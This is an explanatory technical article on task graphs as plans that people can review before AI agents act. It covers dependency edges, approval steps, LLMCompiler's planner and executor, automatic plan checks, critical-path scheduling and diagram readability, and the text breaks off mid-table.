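# Task graphs as reviewable plans of AI agents' work

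## What a task graph says

A task graph is a plan drawn as steps joined by arrows, where each arrow means that one step has to wait for another. Engineers have planned construction projects and software builds this way for decades. Task graphs are also useful for AI agents, which are language models running inside software that lets them execute commands, edit files and call outside services. If an agent sets out its intended work as a graph, a person can review the plan, and reject it if necessary, before the agent starts.

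For example, an agent releasing a new version of a program might fetch the source code, test it, scan it for known security flaws, build the installable package, ask a person to approve the release, publish the package and notify the users.

| Step | Minutes | Waits directly for | Cannot start if this step fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fetch | 2 | nothing | all six other steps |
| test | 10 | fetch | approve, publish, notify |
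| scan | 6 | fetch | approve, publish, notify |
| build | 4 | fetch | approve, publish, notify |
| approve (a person) | 5 | test, scan, build | publish, notify |
| publish | 1 | approve | notify |
| notify | 2 | publish | nothing |

The third column is the whole graph in words. It names eight prerequisites, so the drawing has eight arrows.

### Steps, edges and orders

Each node of the graph is a step, which can be a tool call (a model's request to run a program), a script, a call to a model, or something a person does. Approval by a person is also a step. An edge is an arrow from one step to another. It means that the second step can start only after the first has finished, though it need not start immediately.

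An edge can represent a data dependency or an ordering dependency. The edge from fetch to test is a data dependency, because the tests run on the code that fetch delivers. The edge from approve to publish is an ordering dependency, because the publishing command takes nothing from the approval and would work without it. If a planner forgets the edge from fetch to test, the tests crash for lack of code and somebody notices. Forgetting the edge from approve to publish causes no error, and the package is published without approval.

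Some agent systems distinguish between types of edge in the graph. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification called Agent Spec, which separates data-flow edges from control-flow edges. It also describes a system called GraSP, in which data and state dependencies constrain execution while "order edges" can express a softer kind of precedence. A reviewer should find out which convention a graph uses, because an approval step drawn as a soft preference may not block the work that follows it.

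The graph has no edge from build to publish, even though publish needs the package that build makes, because the chain from build through approve to publish already fixes that order. The notation $u \prec v$ means that some chain of edges leads from step $u$ to step $v$. Seven steps make 21 pairs, and the eight edges put 18 of them in order. The graph leaves the order open for the other three: test and scan, test and build, and scan and build. Mathematicians call $\prec$ a partial order because it can leave some pairs unordered.

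A task graph can be run to completion only if no chain of edges leads back to where it began. A graph that meets this condition is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Suppose somebody added an edge from notify to approve because the approver wanted to see the announcement first. Approve would then wait for notify, notify for publish, and publish for approve, so the run would stop after test, scan and build. Pollock (1962), in *Planning, Scheduling, and Expediting Engineering Projects with the Aid of Electronic Computers*, a thesis written at Argonne National Laboratory, gives a way to catch such loops. Pollock drew activities as arrows between numbered circles, whereas graphs for agents usually show tasks as nodes and dependencies as arrows. Every arrow had to run from a lower number to a higher one, which is impossible in a loop. In Pollock's example, the arrow that breaks the rule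 runs from 10 back to 4.

Pollock's rule amounts to asking for a topological order, a single line-up of all the steps in which every edge points forward. Every DAG has at least one, and a graph with a loop has none. An agent that does the release one step at a time has to follow one of them. Fetch must come first, and approve, publish and notify must come last in that order, so only the middle three can move:

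$$1 \times (3 \times 2 \times 1) \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 6$$

Test, scan and build can run in any order between fetch and approve, so the graph allows six possible orders. With no edges, the seven tasks could run in 7! = 5,040 orders. Whoever approves the graph approves all six, including any they would have objected to if asked.

### The ordinary agent loop

Most agents work in a loop rather than from a graph. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt. If the model replies by requesting a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

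Such an agent may well carry out the release perfectly, in one of the six orders, but nobody could have read that order beforehand. Wei (2026) writes in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* that a dependency such as "modify code, then run tests" exists "only in the context window", the text that the model reads before it picks its next action. Nothing else stops the model from acting out of order. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 use the loop.

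A long context is also a poor place to keep a rule. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which contains the model's understanding of the earlier conversation in encrypted form. An instruction like "never publish before approval" may be preserved, but a reviewer cannot open the encrypted item to check.

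Loops can keep a written plan too. Codex gives the model a tool for updating a task plan, but the same model then both follows the plan and revises it. Wei objects that a revision can overwrite the original and leave no record of which plan governed which action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also has to-do list tools, but according to Anthropic's documentation page *Todo tracking*, they are on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list, but a person who wants to see the plan in advance still needs one, and a developer has to switch it on.

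The log of a finished run shows the order in which the steps ran, but not which steps had to wait for others. The sequence fetch, test, scan, build, approve, publish, notify fits the eight-edge graph, and it fits equally well a plan in which approval was optional and happened to arrive before publication.

Loops do have safeguards. Codex, for example, confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment, and tells the model when to ask the user for permission. But these safeguards cover individual actions, and a person who answers permission requests one at a time never sees how the actions fit together. Some models can also request several tool calls at once, though according to Wei the model decides anew on each turn whether to do so, and may run two independent steps together on one turn and one after the other on the next.

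Wei's paper presents an argument and a design, with no implementation or experiments, so it cannot show that graphs make agents more reliable. Wei also concedes that a flexible system is better when the structure of the work only emerges as the work proceeds, as in open-ended exploration. Fixing the graph suits jobs whose dependencies somebody can spell out at the start, such as a software release, but not jobs like hunting for an unfamiliar bug.

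### Graphs before agents

Pollock traces the Critical Path Method to the chemical company du Pont, where Morgan Walker developed it in 1957 with James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand. Until then, planners mostly used bar charts, which show when each activity happens but not which activities hold up others. Du Pont tested the method on a ten-million-dollar chemical plant. A separate team used it alongside the normal schedulers but had no power over the project. The schedulers picked out early the deliveries they thought critical. The test team entered all 156 deliveries into its network and found seven critical ones, three of which the schedulers had missed. When management changed 40 percent of the plan, updating the network took about a tenth of the original effort, while the schedulers had to redo almost everything.

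A later trial covered the overhaul of a plant where engineers did not know what needed repair until they had taken the equipment apart. They drew several networks, one for each likely situation, and most of the unexpected work fitted into the spare time of activities that were not critical. The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93. This is one company's result, but it suggests that uncertain work can sometimes still be planned with a graph.

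Software took up the idea in build tools. Feldman's *Make* (1978) introduced a program that reads a description file, works out which parts of a program are out of date and rebuilds only those. Feldman wrote it because programmers easily forget which files depend on which others and the exact sequence of operations. The nodes of Make's graph are files (*Recursive Make Considered Harmful*), whereas the nodes of an agent's graph are actions. Workflow engines such as Airflow, Luigi and Prefect start the steps of a graph in order and record how each one went. The code-hosting service GitHub runs the jobs of an automated workflow in parallel unless the author declares a dependency between them (*Using jobs in a workflow*). Business process models represent office procedures in a similar way, and analysts sometimes translate them into Petri nets, a mathematical notation that lets algorithms check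 some properties of a process. Mosaic Projects, a project-management site, traces the precedence diagrams used in project planning, which John Fondahl published in 1961, to the business flow charts of Frank and Lillian Gilbreth.

People want to approve such a plan before it runs partly because mistakes are easier to fix at that stage. Moving an arrow in the graph takes seconds, while recalling a package that thousands of people have installed may be impossible. Make's "make -n" option prints the commands it would run without running them, and Feldman recommends it for this kind of check. An approved plan also gives people something to measure the work against. The US Navy developed PERT, a network method close to du Pont's, for its Polaris missile programme in 1958, and the first purpose Pollock lists for it is measuring current status against approved plans and schedules. Agents' plans give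 people a further reason for review, because a model can write a new graph for every request, and a new graph lacks the track record that gives people some reason to trust a Makefile that has worked every day for a year.

Approving a task graph doesn't guarantee that the work will follow it. The US Department of Defense required its contractors to use PERT, but *Project network models past, present, and future* records that many of them refused to adopt it fully inside their own firms. The network a contractor gave the department may not have been the plan its staff worked from. The same problem arises when an agent draws a graph, gets it approved and then carries on in its ordinary loop. Approval is most useful when software starts the steps directly from the approved graph. LLMCompiler shows that software can run an agent's work from a graph. It turns a request into a graph of tool calls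 and starts each call when its inputs are ready.

### Parallelism, order and the reach of a failure

A reviewer can read three things off the release graph. One is which steps can overlap. At any moment the steps free to start form what Wei calls the ready set:

$$U = \{\, v : v \text{ has not started, and every } u \text{ with an edge } u \to v \text{ has finished} \,\}$$

At the start, $U$ contains only fetch. Two minutes later, it contains test, scan and build. The seven steps take 30 minutes if they run one at a time. If test, scan and build overlap, the total is 2 + 10 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 20 minutes. This is the length of the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, which here is fetch, test, approve, publish, notify. Wei similarly calculates that a bug fix needs 11 turns in a loop and 6 rounds as a graph, assuming that the planner spots every independent step.

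A missing edge implies that two tasks can run at the same time, which may be false. Before drawing two activities side by side, Pollock asked whether doing them at once was technically feasible, whether there was enough space, whether one would make the surroundings hazardous for the other, and whether doing both would take an unreasonable share of resources. These questions apply to software with little change. For example, test and build tasks may write to the same folder or compete for the same memory.

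The graph also shows which task orders the plan allows. In the release graph, publish must wait for approval, but build may run before scan finishes. A careful reviewer might object to that, since building can execute code that nobody has checked yet. Adding an edge from scan to build would prevent it and cut the possible serial orders from six to three. The run would take no longer, because scan and build in succession take 10 minutes, the same as the tests running beside them.

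A failure affects the steps downstream of it, which are listed in the last column of the table. If the scan fails, approve, publish and notify never start. By default, GitHub skips every job that needs a job that failed or was skipped. An author can override this with a conditional expression, so a reviewer has to look for those. If notify fails, no other step is blocked, but the package is already public by then.

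A graph of steps and edges does not show what each step's code does, which files and credentials it touches, whether its output is good, whether anyone can undo it, what the approver examined, or whether the finished job is the one the user wanted. Workflow engines treat what the code does as out of scope. According to Apache Airflow's documentation page *DAGs*, the graph controls the order of tasks, their retries and their timeouts, but not what happens inside them. A mismatch between the finished job and what the user wanted is harder to fix with better software because, as Liu and colleagues observe, an executor can correctly run a specification that does not match the intended task.

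## How an agent turns a request into a graph and runs it

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMCompiler, which uses a language model to write the plan and ordinary software to carry it out. The idea comes from compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions and work out which instructions a processor can execute at the same time. LLMCompiler consists of a planner, a task fetching unit and an executor.

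### From a request to numbered calls

The planner is a language model. It receives the user's request, a description of each tool with its arguments, and optionally some example plans. Its prompt tells it to number the calls in increasing order and to write a dollar sign and a number wherever a call needs the output of an earlier one. If a user asks for version 2.4 of the program and the agent has a tool for each of the seven steps, the planner could write this:

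```
1. fetch("v2.4")
2. test($1)
3. scan($1)
4. build($1)
5. approve($2, $3, $4)
6. publish($4, $5)
7. notify($6)
8. finish()
```

The `$1` is a placeholder for whatever fetch returns, here a folder of source code. Every placeholder creates an edge, so `test($1)` creates the edge from fetch to test. The last line calls a built-in function that ends the plan and collects the results. The plan has nine placeholders although the release graph has eight edges, because publish also needs the location of the package from build. This extra edge from build to publish does not change the order of the tasks.

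The `$5` in line 6 is easier to forget because the publishing command does not use the approval. In this format, though, a call can wait for another call only by mentioning its output. If the planner writes `publish($4)`, publishing starts at minute 6, as soon as the package exists, and the package is public at minute 7. The scan ends at minute 8 and the tests at minute 12, so the person receives the approval request five minutes after publication.

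Other formats have a separate place for dependencies. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) studies plans for answering questions about customer calls, where each step has a "depends_on" field with the numbers of the steps that must finish first. A planner using that format can list approve as a dependency of publish without inventing an argument for it. *OrchDAG* (2025) uses both placeholders and a dependency list, so a program can compare them and flag a step that uses another step's output without listing that step as a dependency.

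LLMCompiler's planner is instructed to make plans as parallel as possible, which discourages cautious edges such as one from scan to build. It is also told not to write comments, so reviewers get a plan that doesn't explain any of its edges. The example plans are probably the best place to teach the planner that publish always depends on the approval, since Kim and colleagues use them to show how the steps of a particular kind of job depend on each other.

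### Running the calls

The task fetching unit is a simple queue that needs no language model. It holds each call until the outputs it refers to exist, then replaces the placeholders with those outputs. Its policy is greedy, so it sends each call to the executor as soon as the call is ready. The executor runs the calls it receives in parallel. A tool can be a calculator, a web service or another agent.

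When fetch finishes in the release, the folder's location replaces `$1` in three lines, and test, scan and build start together. Approve starts later and receives a test report, a scan report and a package.

A language model then reads the collected results and either answers the user or asks the planner for another plan. Kim and colleagues tested this replanning on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The planner cannot write the second round of calls until a model has scored the partial solutions from the first. With GPT-4, LLMCompiler took 83.6 seconds per puzzle and solved 75 percent of the puzzles. Tree-of-Thoughts, which explores the same partial solutions sequentially, took 241.2 seconds and solved 74 percent. Each new plan is a new graph that nobody has approved yet.

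LLMCompiler can also start work before the planner has finished writing. The planner streams its calls, and each one runs as soon as its inputs exist, so early steps may finish before a reviewer can read the whole plan. A system that asks for approval has to turn streaming off. Turning it off raised the average time from 16.69 to 21.72 seconds on ParallelQA, a set of questions that need searches and arithmetic. It added less than 0.2 seconds on the two simpler benchmarks, and even a few seconds hardly matter in a release that takes 20 minutes.

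ReWOO, a 2023 system, had already separated planning from running tools. Xu and colleagues built it to save tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. According to Kim and colleagues, it doesn't run tool calls in parallel or replan.

### Checks before a person looks

Since the plan is structured text, a program can examine it before any tool runs and spare the reviewer some of the mistakes.

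| Check | What the program does | Mistake it would catch in the release plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Parses the text and looks for missing fields and repeated numbers | Two steps with the number 4 |
| Known tools | Looks up each name in the list of tools | `sign()`, if no such tool exists |
| Valid arguments | Looks for required arguments and compares their types | `publish()` without a package |
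| No missing references | Looks for the step behind each placeholder | `approve($2, $3, $9)` |
| No cycle | Tries to put all the steps in one order | `build($5)`, since approve already waits for build |
| One final step | Follows the edges from every step to the end | An approval that leads nowhere |

Several recent systems run checks of this kind. *SPIN* (2026) describes a validator that, before any tool call, rejects industrial maintenance plans with missing fields, unknown agents or references to later steps. *AgenticData* (2025) checks a plan's tool names and parameters against those the tool server offers, and runs existing syntax checkers on any database queries and Python code. *DynSTEER* (2026) applies a stricter test to the graphs it uses to evaluate agents. A placeholder must refer to an output that the earlier step declares, and the receiving argument must accept that type of data.

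Cycles are easy to exclude by allowing each step to depend only on steps with lower numbers. Nathan and colleagues do this, much as Pollock did with his numbered circles, and LLMCompiler's prompt includes the same rule. A model can still break the rule, so Nathan and colleagues also run a program that rejects any plan with a cycle.

The requirement of a single final step comes from *OrchBench* (2026), which checks that every task leads to it. The check would catch the mistake in `publish($4)` if the plan ended at line 7, because no step would depend on `approve`. But if the program treats `finish()` as waiting for all the earlier calls, every step leads to the end and the check misses the mistake.

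*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) measured how much such checks catch in a system for data processing. GPT-4o-mini chose steps from a fixed list and filled in their parameters, and the system refused to run any plan that failed one of seven checks. The system completed 278 of 300 tasks, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 202 and 187 by writing ordinary Python code. The checks stopped nine of the 22 failed plans, mostly because the model had connected a step that returns a database connection to one that expects a file path. The other 13 passed every check, ran without an error and produced the wrong output. In those 13, the model had written the counting into a database query, which the checks treated as plain text, and the result lacked a column that the task required.

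The comparison with free-form code probably makes the system look better than it is, because Harikumar designed the tasks to suit the available steps. The tests also barely exercised the cycle check, because the test software first replaced any malformed list of edges with a simple chain. All the plans were straight lines, and the system would reject the release graph because approve has three incoming edges.

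Still, one of Harikumar's fixes would help with the missing approval. During development, a sorting step used its default direction whenever the planner did not specify one, and sorted the output in the wrong order. Harikumar made the direction a required parameter, so a plan that omitted it failed the check. Likewise, `publish` could require an argument of type "approval" that only the approve step returns. The plan with `publish($4)` would then fail the check before anything ran.

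A language model could also look for these mistakes, but *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) argues that it cannot replace a fixed program, however many defects it finds, because it cannot guarantee that it will find the next one. The experiments planted missing fields, duplicate identifiers, dangling references and cycles in graphs of written arguments, and compared Gemini 3.7 Flash with a validator. The argument should also apply to task graphs, which can have the same defects. However, a validator checks only the properties that somebody has declared. It will not check "publish only after approval", for example, until somebody writes that into a tool definition or a separate rule.

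### What LLMCompiler gained in 2023

Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct, a 2022 form of the agent loop that makes one tool call at a time, and with parallel function calling, which OpenAI announced while they were working on the paper. They ran the three benchmarks in November 2023, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for HotpotQA and Movie Recommendation and GPT-4 Turbo for ParallelQA, so the results are for models that are now several generations old.

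| Benchmark | Method | Seconds per question | Dollars per 1,000 questions | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | ReAct | 7.12 | 5.00 | 62.47 |
| HotpotQA | OpenAI parallel calls | 4.42 | 2.66 | 62.05 |
| HotpotQA | LLMCompiler | 3.95 | 1.47 | 62.00 |
| Movie Recommendation | ReAct | 20.47 | 20.46 | 72.47 |
| Movie Recommendation | OpenAI parallel calls | 7.42 | 6.14 | 77.00 |
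| Movie Recommendation | LLMCompiler | 5.47 | 3.04 | 77.13 |
| ParallelQA | ReAct | 35.90 | 480 | 89.09 |
| ParallelQA | OpenAI parallel calls | 19.29 | 260 | 87.32 |
| ParallelQA | LLMCompiler | 16.69 | 103 | 89.38 |

LLMCompiler's headline figures, 3.7 times faster and 6.7 times cheaper than ReAct, come from Movie Recommendation, where each question needs eight independent searches. ParallelQA is closer to a release because its calls depend on each other. For example, to find which of two merged pairs of US states would have the higher population density, the agent has to look up the states before it can calculate the answer. On ParallelQA's 113 questions, LLMCompiler was 2.15 times faster and 4.65 times cheaper than ReAct, with nearly the same accuracy.

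Most of the cost saving comes from calling the model less often. ReAct sends the growing history back to the model after each search, whereas LLMCompiler's planner writes all the calls at once. OpenAI's parallel calls need one request to the model for the searches, another for the sums and a third for the comparison.

A full plan also avoided ReAct's tendency to stop too soon. LLMCompiler finished all eight searches in 99 percent of the movie questions, while the original ReAct stopped before the eighth in about 85 percent of them and got 68.60 percent right. The researchers then added instructions against stopping early and repeating calls, and the table's times and accuracies for ReAct on HotpotQA and Movie Recommendation come from that improved version. A loop can, however, respond to a failed search by trying another spelling of the name, which gave ReAct the better answer in less than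 3 percent of HotpotQA cases.

LLMCompiler got 36 ParallelQA answers wrong in total. The planner caused only three of these errors, and the tools caused most of the others, for example by mishandling units. In one type of planner error, a call referred to the wrong earlier step. A check for missing references cannot catch this because the step exists, so the accuracy of predicted edges needs a separate test.

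LLMCompiler can be slower than ReAct. In a simulated online shop with GPT-4, it took 26.73 seconds per task and ReAct took 19.90, largely because of the planning. However, it chose the right product more often (55.6 percent against 35.2).

### Reading the running time off the graph

The release takes 20 minutes if every ready step can start at once. To work this out for any graph, go through the steps in a topological order and calculate the earliest time each one can finish:

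$$F(v) = d(v) + \max_{u \to v} F(u)$$

Here $d(v)$ is the duration of step $v$, and the maximum runs over the steps that $v$ waits for directly. Fetch finishes at minute 2, build at 6, scan at 8 and test at 12. Approve can start only after the last of these, so it finishes at 12 + 5 = 17, followed by publish at 18 and notify at 20. The largest finish time, 20 minutes, is the length of the critical path. It is written $T_\infty$ because it is the running time with unlimited workers, where a worker is anything that can run one step at a time.

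The total work $T_1$ is the running time with one worker, 30 minutes here. Parallelism can speed up the release by at most

$$\frac{T_1}{T_\infty} = \frac{30}{20} = 1.5$$

Buying more machines does not raise this limit. Shortening test helps only until it takes 6 minutes, the same as scan, at which point the release takes 16 minutes. Speeding up build does not shorten the release, and build could take 6 minutes longer without delaying it. The approval is also on the critical path, so if the approver takes an hour instead of 5 minutes, the release takes 75 minutes.

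Most systems have a limited number of workers, $p$. The running time $T_p$ cannot be less than $T_\infty$ or less than $T_1/p$. For an upper limit there is a result by the mathematician Ronald Graham, which applies to any greedy schedule, meaning one that never leaves a worker idle while a step is ready:

$$T_p \le T_\infty + \frac{T_1 - T_\infty}{p}$$

Whenever a worker is idle, all the ready steps must already be running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can happen for at most $T_\infty$ minutes in total. The rest of the time, all $p$ workers are busy and get through work $p$ times as fast as one worker would.

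With two workers, the bound for the release is 20 + 10/2 = 25 minutes. Two workers can do better than that. At minute 2 they have a choice of three ready steps:

| Steps the two workers start at minute 2 | When the third step runs | End of the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| test and scan | build, minutes 8 to 12 | minute 20 |
| test and build | scan, minutes 6 to 12 | minute 20 |
| scan and build | test, minutes 6 to 16 | minute 24 |

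Two workers are therefore enough to reach the 20-minute minimum, provided that one of them starts with test. If the executor takes ready calls in numerical order, a planner that lists scan and build before test makes the release four minutes longer, even though the edges are the same. These calculations assume that the machine has enough capacity to run steps at the same time without slowing them down.

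For short tasks, the model's planning time matters as well. Running the eight searches of a Movie Recommendation question in parallel could in theory make it eight times as fast, but Kim and colleagues measured a speed-up of 3.74. Writing the plan took 1.88 seconds and composing the final answer took 1.62, well over half of the 5.47-second total. The answer also has to wait for the slowest search, which took 1.13 seconds on average, nearly double the 0.61-second average for all searches.

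### Parallel calls without a graph

An agent loop can also save time without a plan when the model requests several tool calls in one reply and the software returns all the results together before the model's next turn. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *W&D*, using BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. They ran GPT-5 on 100 BrowseComp tasks and inserted a message before each turn that told the model how many calls to make.

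The average task took 904 seconds with three calls per turn and 1,523 seconds with one. Three calls per turn also cut the cost of the 100 tasks from $102.5 to $65.7, and turns per task from 45.7 to 23.8. Accuracy rose from 66 to 68 percent, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. Accuracy was lower with more calls, at 60 percent with five per turn and 63 percent with eight. The best result, 74 percent, came from making three calls per turn at first, then two, then one. The two open models in the study gained little accuracy, with DeepSeek-V3.2 going from 38 to 39 percent and Qwen3 from 8 to 11.

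Some of the advantage comes from decisions that can't be planned in advance because they depend on what earlier calls return. In one case, the agent needed tuition fees from a PDF that its tool had failed to read, and the model that summarised pages for it invented an answer. The agent accepted this answer when it made one call per turn. With several calls per turn, it got conflicting invented answers, noticed the conflict and searched again.

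For the release, calling tools turn by turn would take about as long as running the graph. The model would fetch the code, run test, scan and build together, then do approve, publish and notify one at a time, which takes 20 minutes plus a little time for the model to think. The graph is faster when the branches are uneven. Suppose the agent also had to spend 7 minutes installing the finished package on a clean machine before the approval. With a graph, the installation would start at minute 6 and the release would end at minute 21. An agent that waits for all the results of a turn would start the installation at minute 12 and finish the release at minute 27.

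The reviewer loses a few minutes and also the chance to check the plan in advance. While test, scan and build are running, the publish step exists only in the model's reasoning, if at all, so nobody can check that it will wait for approval. A program can still check the name and arguments of each call as it comes, but until the model has chosen the later calls, the program cannot look for an approval that no later step depends on or calculate a critical path. *GRAFT* (2026) similarly says that when agents decide after each result, it is difficult to guarantee a valid order of tools before execution. The reviewer could ask to approve each batch, but at the fourth turn would see a request to publish and have to work out from the log whether the tests had passed.

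Requiring a whole plan in advance can also make an agent less successful when it first has to find suitable tools in a large library. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ParaAgent*, using GPT-4.1 on the ToolBench benchmark. ReAct solved 34.1 percent of the tasks when it had to choose its tools before starting, and 53.0 percent when it could search for more along the way. ReWOO, which also had a fixed set of tools, solved 37.0 percent. This is a strong argument against complete plans for unfamiliar work, but it hardly applies to a release, where the tools are the same every time.

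Yue and colleagues propose a compromise. Their agent alternates between searching for tools and using them, and before each round of use it writes a small graph of the calls and their dependencies. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained to work this way, solved 59.9 percent of the ToolBench tasks, while GPT-4.1 solved 55.5 percent making parallel calls without a graph. Parallel calls alone did not help an untrained model of the same size, which solved 30.9 percent with one call at a time and 29.3 percent with parallel calls that ignored dependencies. The training also rewarded the agent for graphs that matched known dependencies between the tools. Without this reward, success on the first attempt fell from 49.7 to 44.6 percent, and the researchers suspect that the agent was making some calls before their inputs were ready. They simulated the tools and used language models as judges, so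 the gain might be smaller with real services.

A reviewer of such an agent would receive several small graphs instead of one large one. Each would be easy to read, but the agent writes the later graphs only after running the earlier ones, and by then some of its actions may be impossible to undo.

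## Drawing the graph so that a reviewer can understand it

A program can reject a plan that refers to a missing step, but a reviewer still has to notice that the build starts before the security scan has finished. Some drawings make this easier to see than others, even when they allow the same runs. Researchers have studied the problem in business process diagrams, which companies draw to document procedures such as handling a complaint. These diagrams also use boxes for activities and arrows for their order, so some of the results should carry over to task graphs.

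### What makes a diagram hard to read

Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso (2007), in *What Makes Process Models Understandable?*, gave a questionnaire to 73 students taking courses on process modelling in Eindhoven, Madeira and Vienna. The students understood a diagram less well when its connectors, the small circles where routes divide or reunite, had more arrows attached on average. Diagrams with more OR-joins were also harder to understand. An OR-join waits for every branch that has started, which could be any number of them, so the reader has to trace the diagram backwards to find out which branches it is waiting for.

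Students who had trained longer in process modelling, especially in recognising block structures and deadlocks (steps that wait for each other forever), also understood the diagrams better. An engineer who has never read a task graph may therefore need some practice before reviewing one. All these results are correlations, and answering questions about a diagram is probably easier than deciding whether to approve the work it describes.

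Several numbers describe how complicated a diagram is. The table calculates them for the release graph, with its seven steps and eight arrows.

| Metric | Meaning | Release graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Number of nodes | 7 |
| Density | Arrows divided by the number of possible arrows, $n(n-1)$ for $n$ nodes | 8/42 = 0.19 |
| Average degree | Arrows in and out of a node, averaged over all nodes | 16/7 = 2.29 |
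| Average connector degree | The same average over splits and joins only | (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 |
| Nesting depth | Largest number of splits that a step lies inside | 1 |
| Control-flow complexity | Sum of a score for each split | 1 |

The average connector degree depends on the notation. In the release graph, fetch acts as the split, with three arrows, and approve acts as the join, with four. A business process diagram of the same plan would add a separate connector after fetch and another before approve. Each connector would have four arrows, so the average would be 4. The diagram would have nine nodes and ten arrows.

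Density is hard to compare between graphs of different sizes. A chain of $n$ steps has $n-1$ arrows and therefore a density of $1/n$. A chain of 50 steps has a density of 0.02 and a chain of five has a density of 0.2, although the longer chain is hardly easier to review.

Control-flow complexity, a metric devised by Jorge Cardoso, adds up the possible outcomes at each split. For a split with $n$ branches, the score is

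$$
\text{score} =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{for an AND split, which starts all branches} \\
n & \text{for an XOR split, which starts exactly one} \\
2^n - 1 & \text{for an OR split, which starts at least one}
\end{cases}
$$

With three branches the scores are 1, 3 and 7. Cardoso found that the total correlates with how complex people think a process is, but it reflects little about parallel work. An agent's plan that starts ten steps at once still scores 1, even though those steps form 45 pairs, and the two steps in any pair might write to the same file.

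### Seven guidelines and their evidence

*Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)* (Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst, 2009) turns this research into advice for people with little training in drawing process diagrams. It draws on the questionnaire and on two collections of diagrams that researchers had checked for errors, 600 from a reference model by the software company SAP and 2,000 from industry. Twenty-one professional modellers also ranked the guidelines by how much each would improve understanding, from 1 (most) to 7 (least), and the last column shows the average ranks.

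| Guideline | Evidence | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the model structured | Unstructured diagrams contain more errors, and people understand them less easily | 2.8 |
| Split up a model with more than 50 elements | Above this size, the probability of an error tends to exceed 50% | 3.5 |
| Use as few elements as possible | Larger diagrams are harder to understand and contain more errors | 3.8 |
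| Label activities with a verb and an object | 29 postgraduate students judged such labels less ambiguous and more useful | 4.0 |
| Limit the arrows at each element | More arrows per element go with worse understanding and more errors | 4.1 |
| Use one start and one end | More starts and ends go with more errors | 4.8 |
| Avoid OR connectors | Diagrams with only AND and XOR contain fewer errors | 5.0 |

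Random ranking would give every guideline an average of 4.0, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little. Much of the evidence also concerns mistakes people made when drawing the diagrams. A diagram that is easy to draw incorrectly may well be hard to read, but the error counts don't show this directly.

Mendling and colleagues applied the guidelines to a Dutch government agency's diagram for handling complaints. They removed events that added nothing, shortened the labels and split a connector that had six arrows into two smaller ones. This cut the diagram from 37 elements to 31 without changing the behaviour it allowed. Splitting the connector added an element, though, so the guidelines can conflict. Based on the ranking, the researchers suggest splitting only connectors with unusually many arrows.

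Applying the top-ranked guideline to a task graph takes some care. In a structured diagram, every split has a matching join of the same type, like the brackets in a formula. The release graph is structured because the split after fetch matches the join before approve. Suppose the agent adds two steps: a trial installation, which waits for test and build, and a list of the package's contents, which waits only for build. Approve now waits for both new steps and for scan. The graph is no longer structured, because build leads to both new steps and test leads to only one.

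One repair is to make the contents list wait for test as well. This adds an ordering dependency that the work doesn't need, but it delays nothing if the trial installation takes longer than the list. The other repair is to draw build twice. Mendling and colleagues do something similar in the complaints diagram, drawing the archiving step once on each alternative route. That is harmless because the agency follows only one route. In the release, both copies of build would run, so the agent might publish a different package from the one that passed the trial installation.

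Leaving out redundant arrows can also remove information. Omitting the redundant arrow from build to publish keeps the release graph's average degree at 2.29 instead of 2.57, but the drawing then doesn't show that publish uses the package from build. Similarly, if a cautious reviewer adds an arrow from scan to build, the existing arrows from fetch to build and from scan to approve become redundant. Removing both would leave seven arrows, down from the original eight, but the drawing would no longer show that the approver receives the scan report directly. A planning tool could show such redundant data dependencies as thin lines that the reviewer can switch on.

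The label "publish package" is clearer than "publication", and "publish package to the public download site" is better still for a reviewer, because the destination determines who can install the package. Mendling and colleagues shortened "Complaint to be written down with form AZ2" to "Write down complaint", but warned that the diagram's purpose determines whether the shorter label loses something essential. When a reviewer has to approve the plan, the labels should probably keep any detail that would change the reviewer's decision.

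Expecting a single end helps a reader spot the missing approval from the previous section. With `publish($4)`, a drawing of the seven steps has two ends, notify and approve, so the reader can see that no step depends on the approval. Adding `finish()` to the drawing can hide the mistake from a reader, just as it can from the automatic check. Drawing everything in one direction should also help. The professional modellers recommended left to right or top to bottom, though the guidelines do not cover layout.

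### How large is too large?

The limit of 50 elements comes from errors made in drawing the 2,000 industrial diagrams, so it does not show that readers' understanding drops sharply at that size. Large diagrams may also contain more errors because they describe complicated procedures. If so, splitting them up would not remove all the extra errors.

The count includes activities, events and connectors. The release has seven steps, two connectors, a start event and an end event, which makes 11 elements. At the same ratio, a larger plan would reach 50 elements at about 32 steps.

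An agent's planner may make mistakes at different plan sizes than a human modeller does. A team could find its own size limit by planting a known mistake, such as a missing arrow into the "publish" step, in plans of 10, 20 and 40 steps and counting how often its reviewers find it.

### Hiding steps in a subgraph

A common way to shorten a graph is to replace several steps with one box that the reader can open. Mendling and colleagues suggest doing this for parts with a single entry and a single exit. In the release, test, scan and build qualify:

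| Drawing | Boxes | Arrows | What the reader sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full graph | 7 | 8 | Three steps overlap before the approval |
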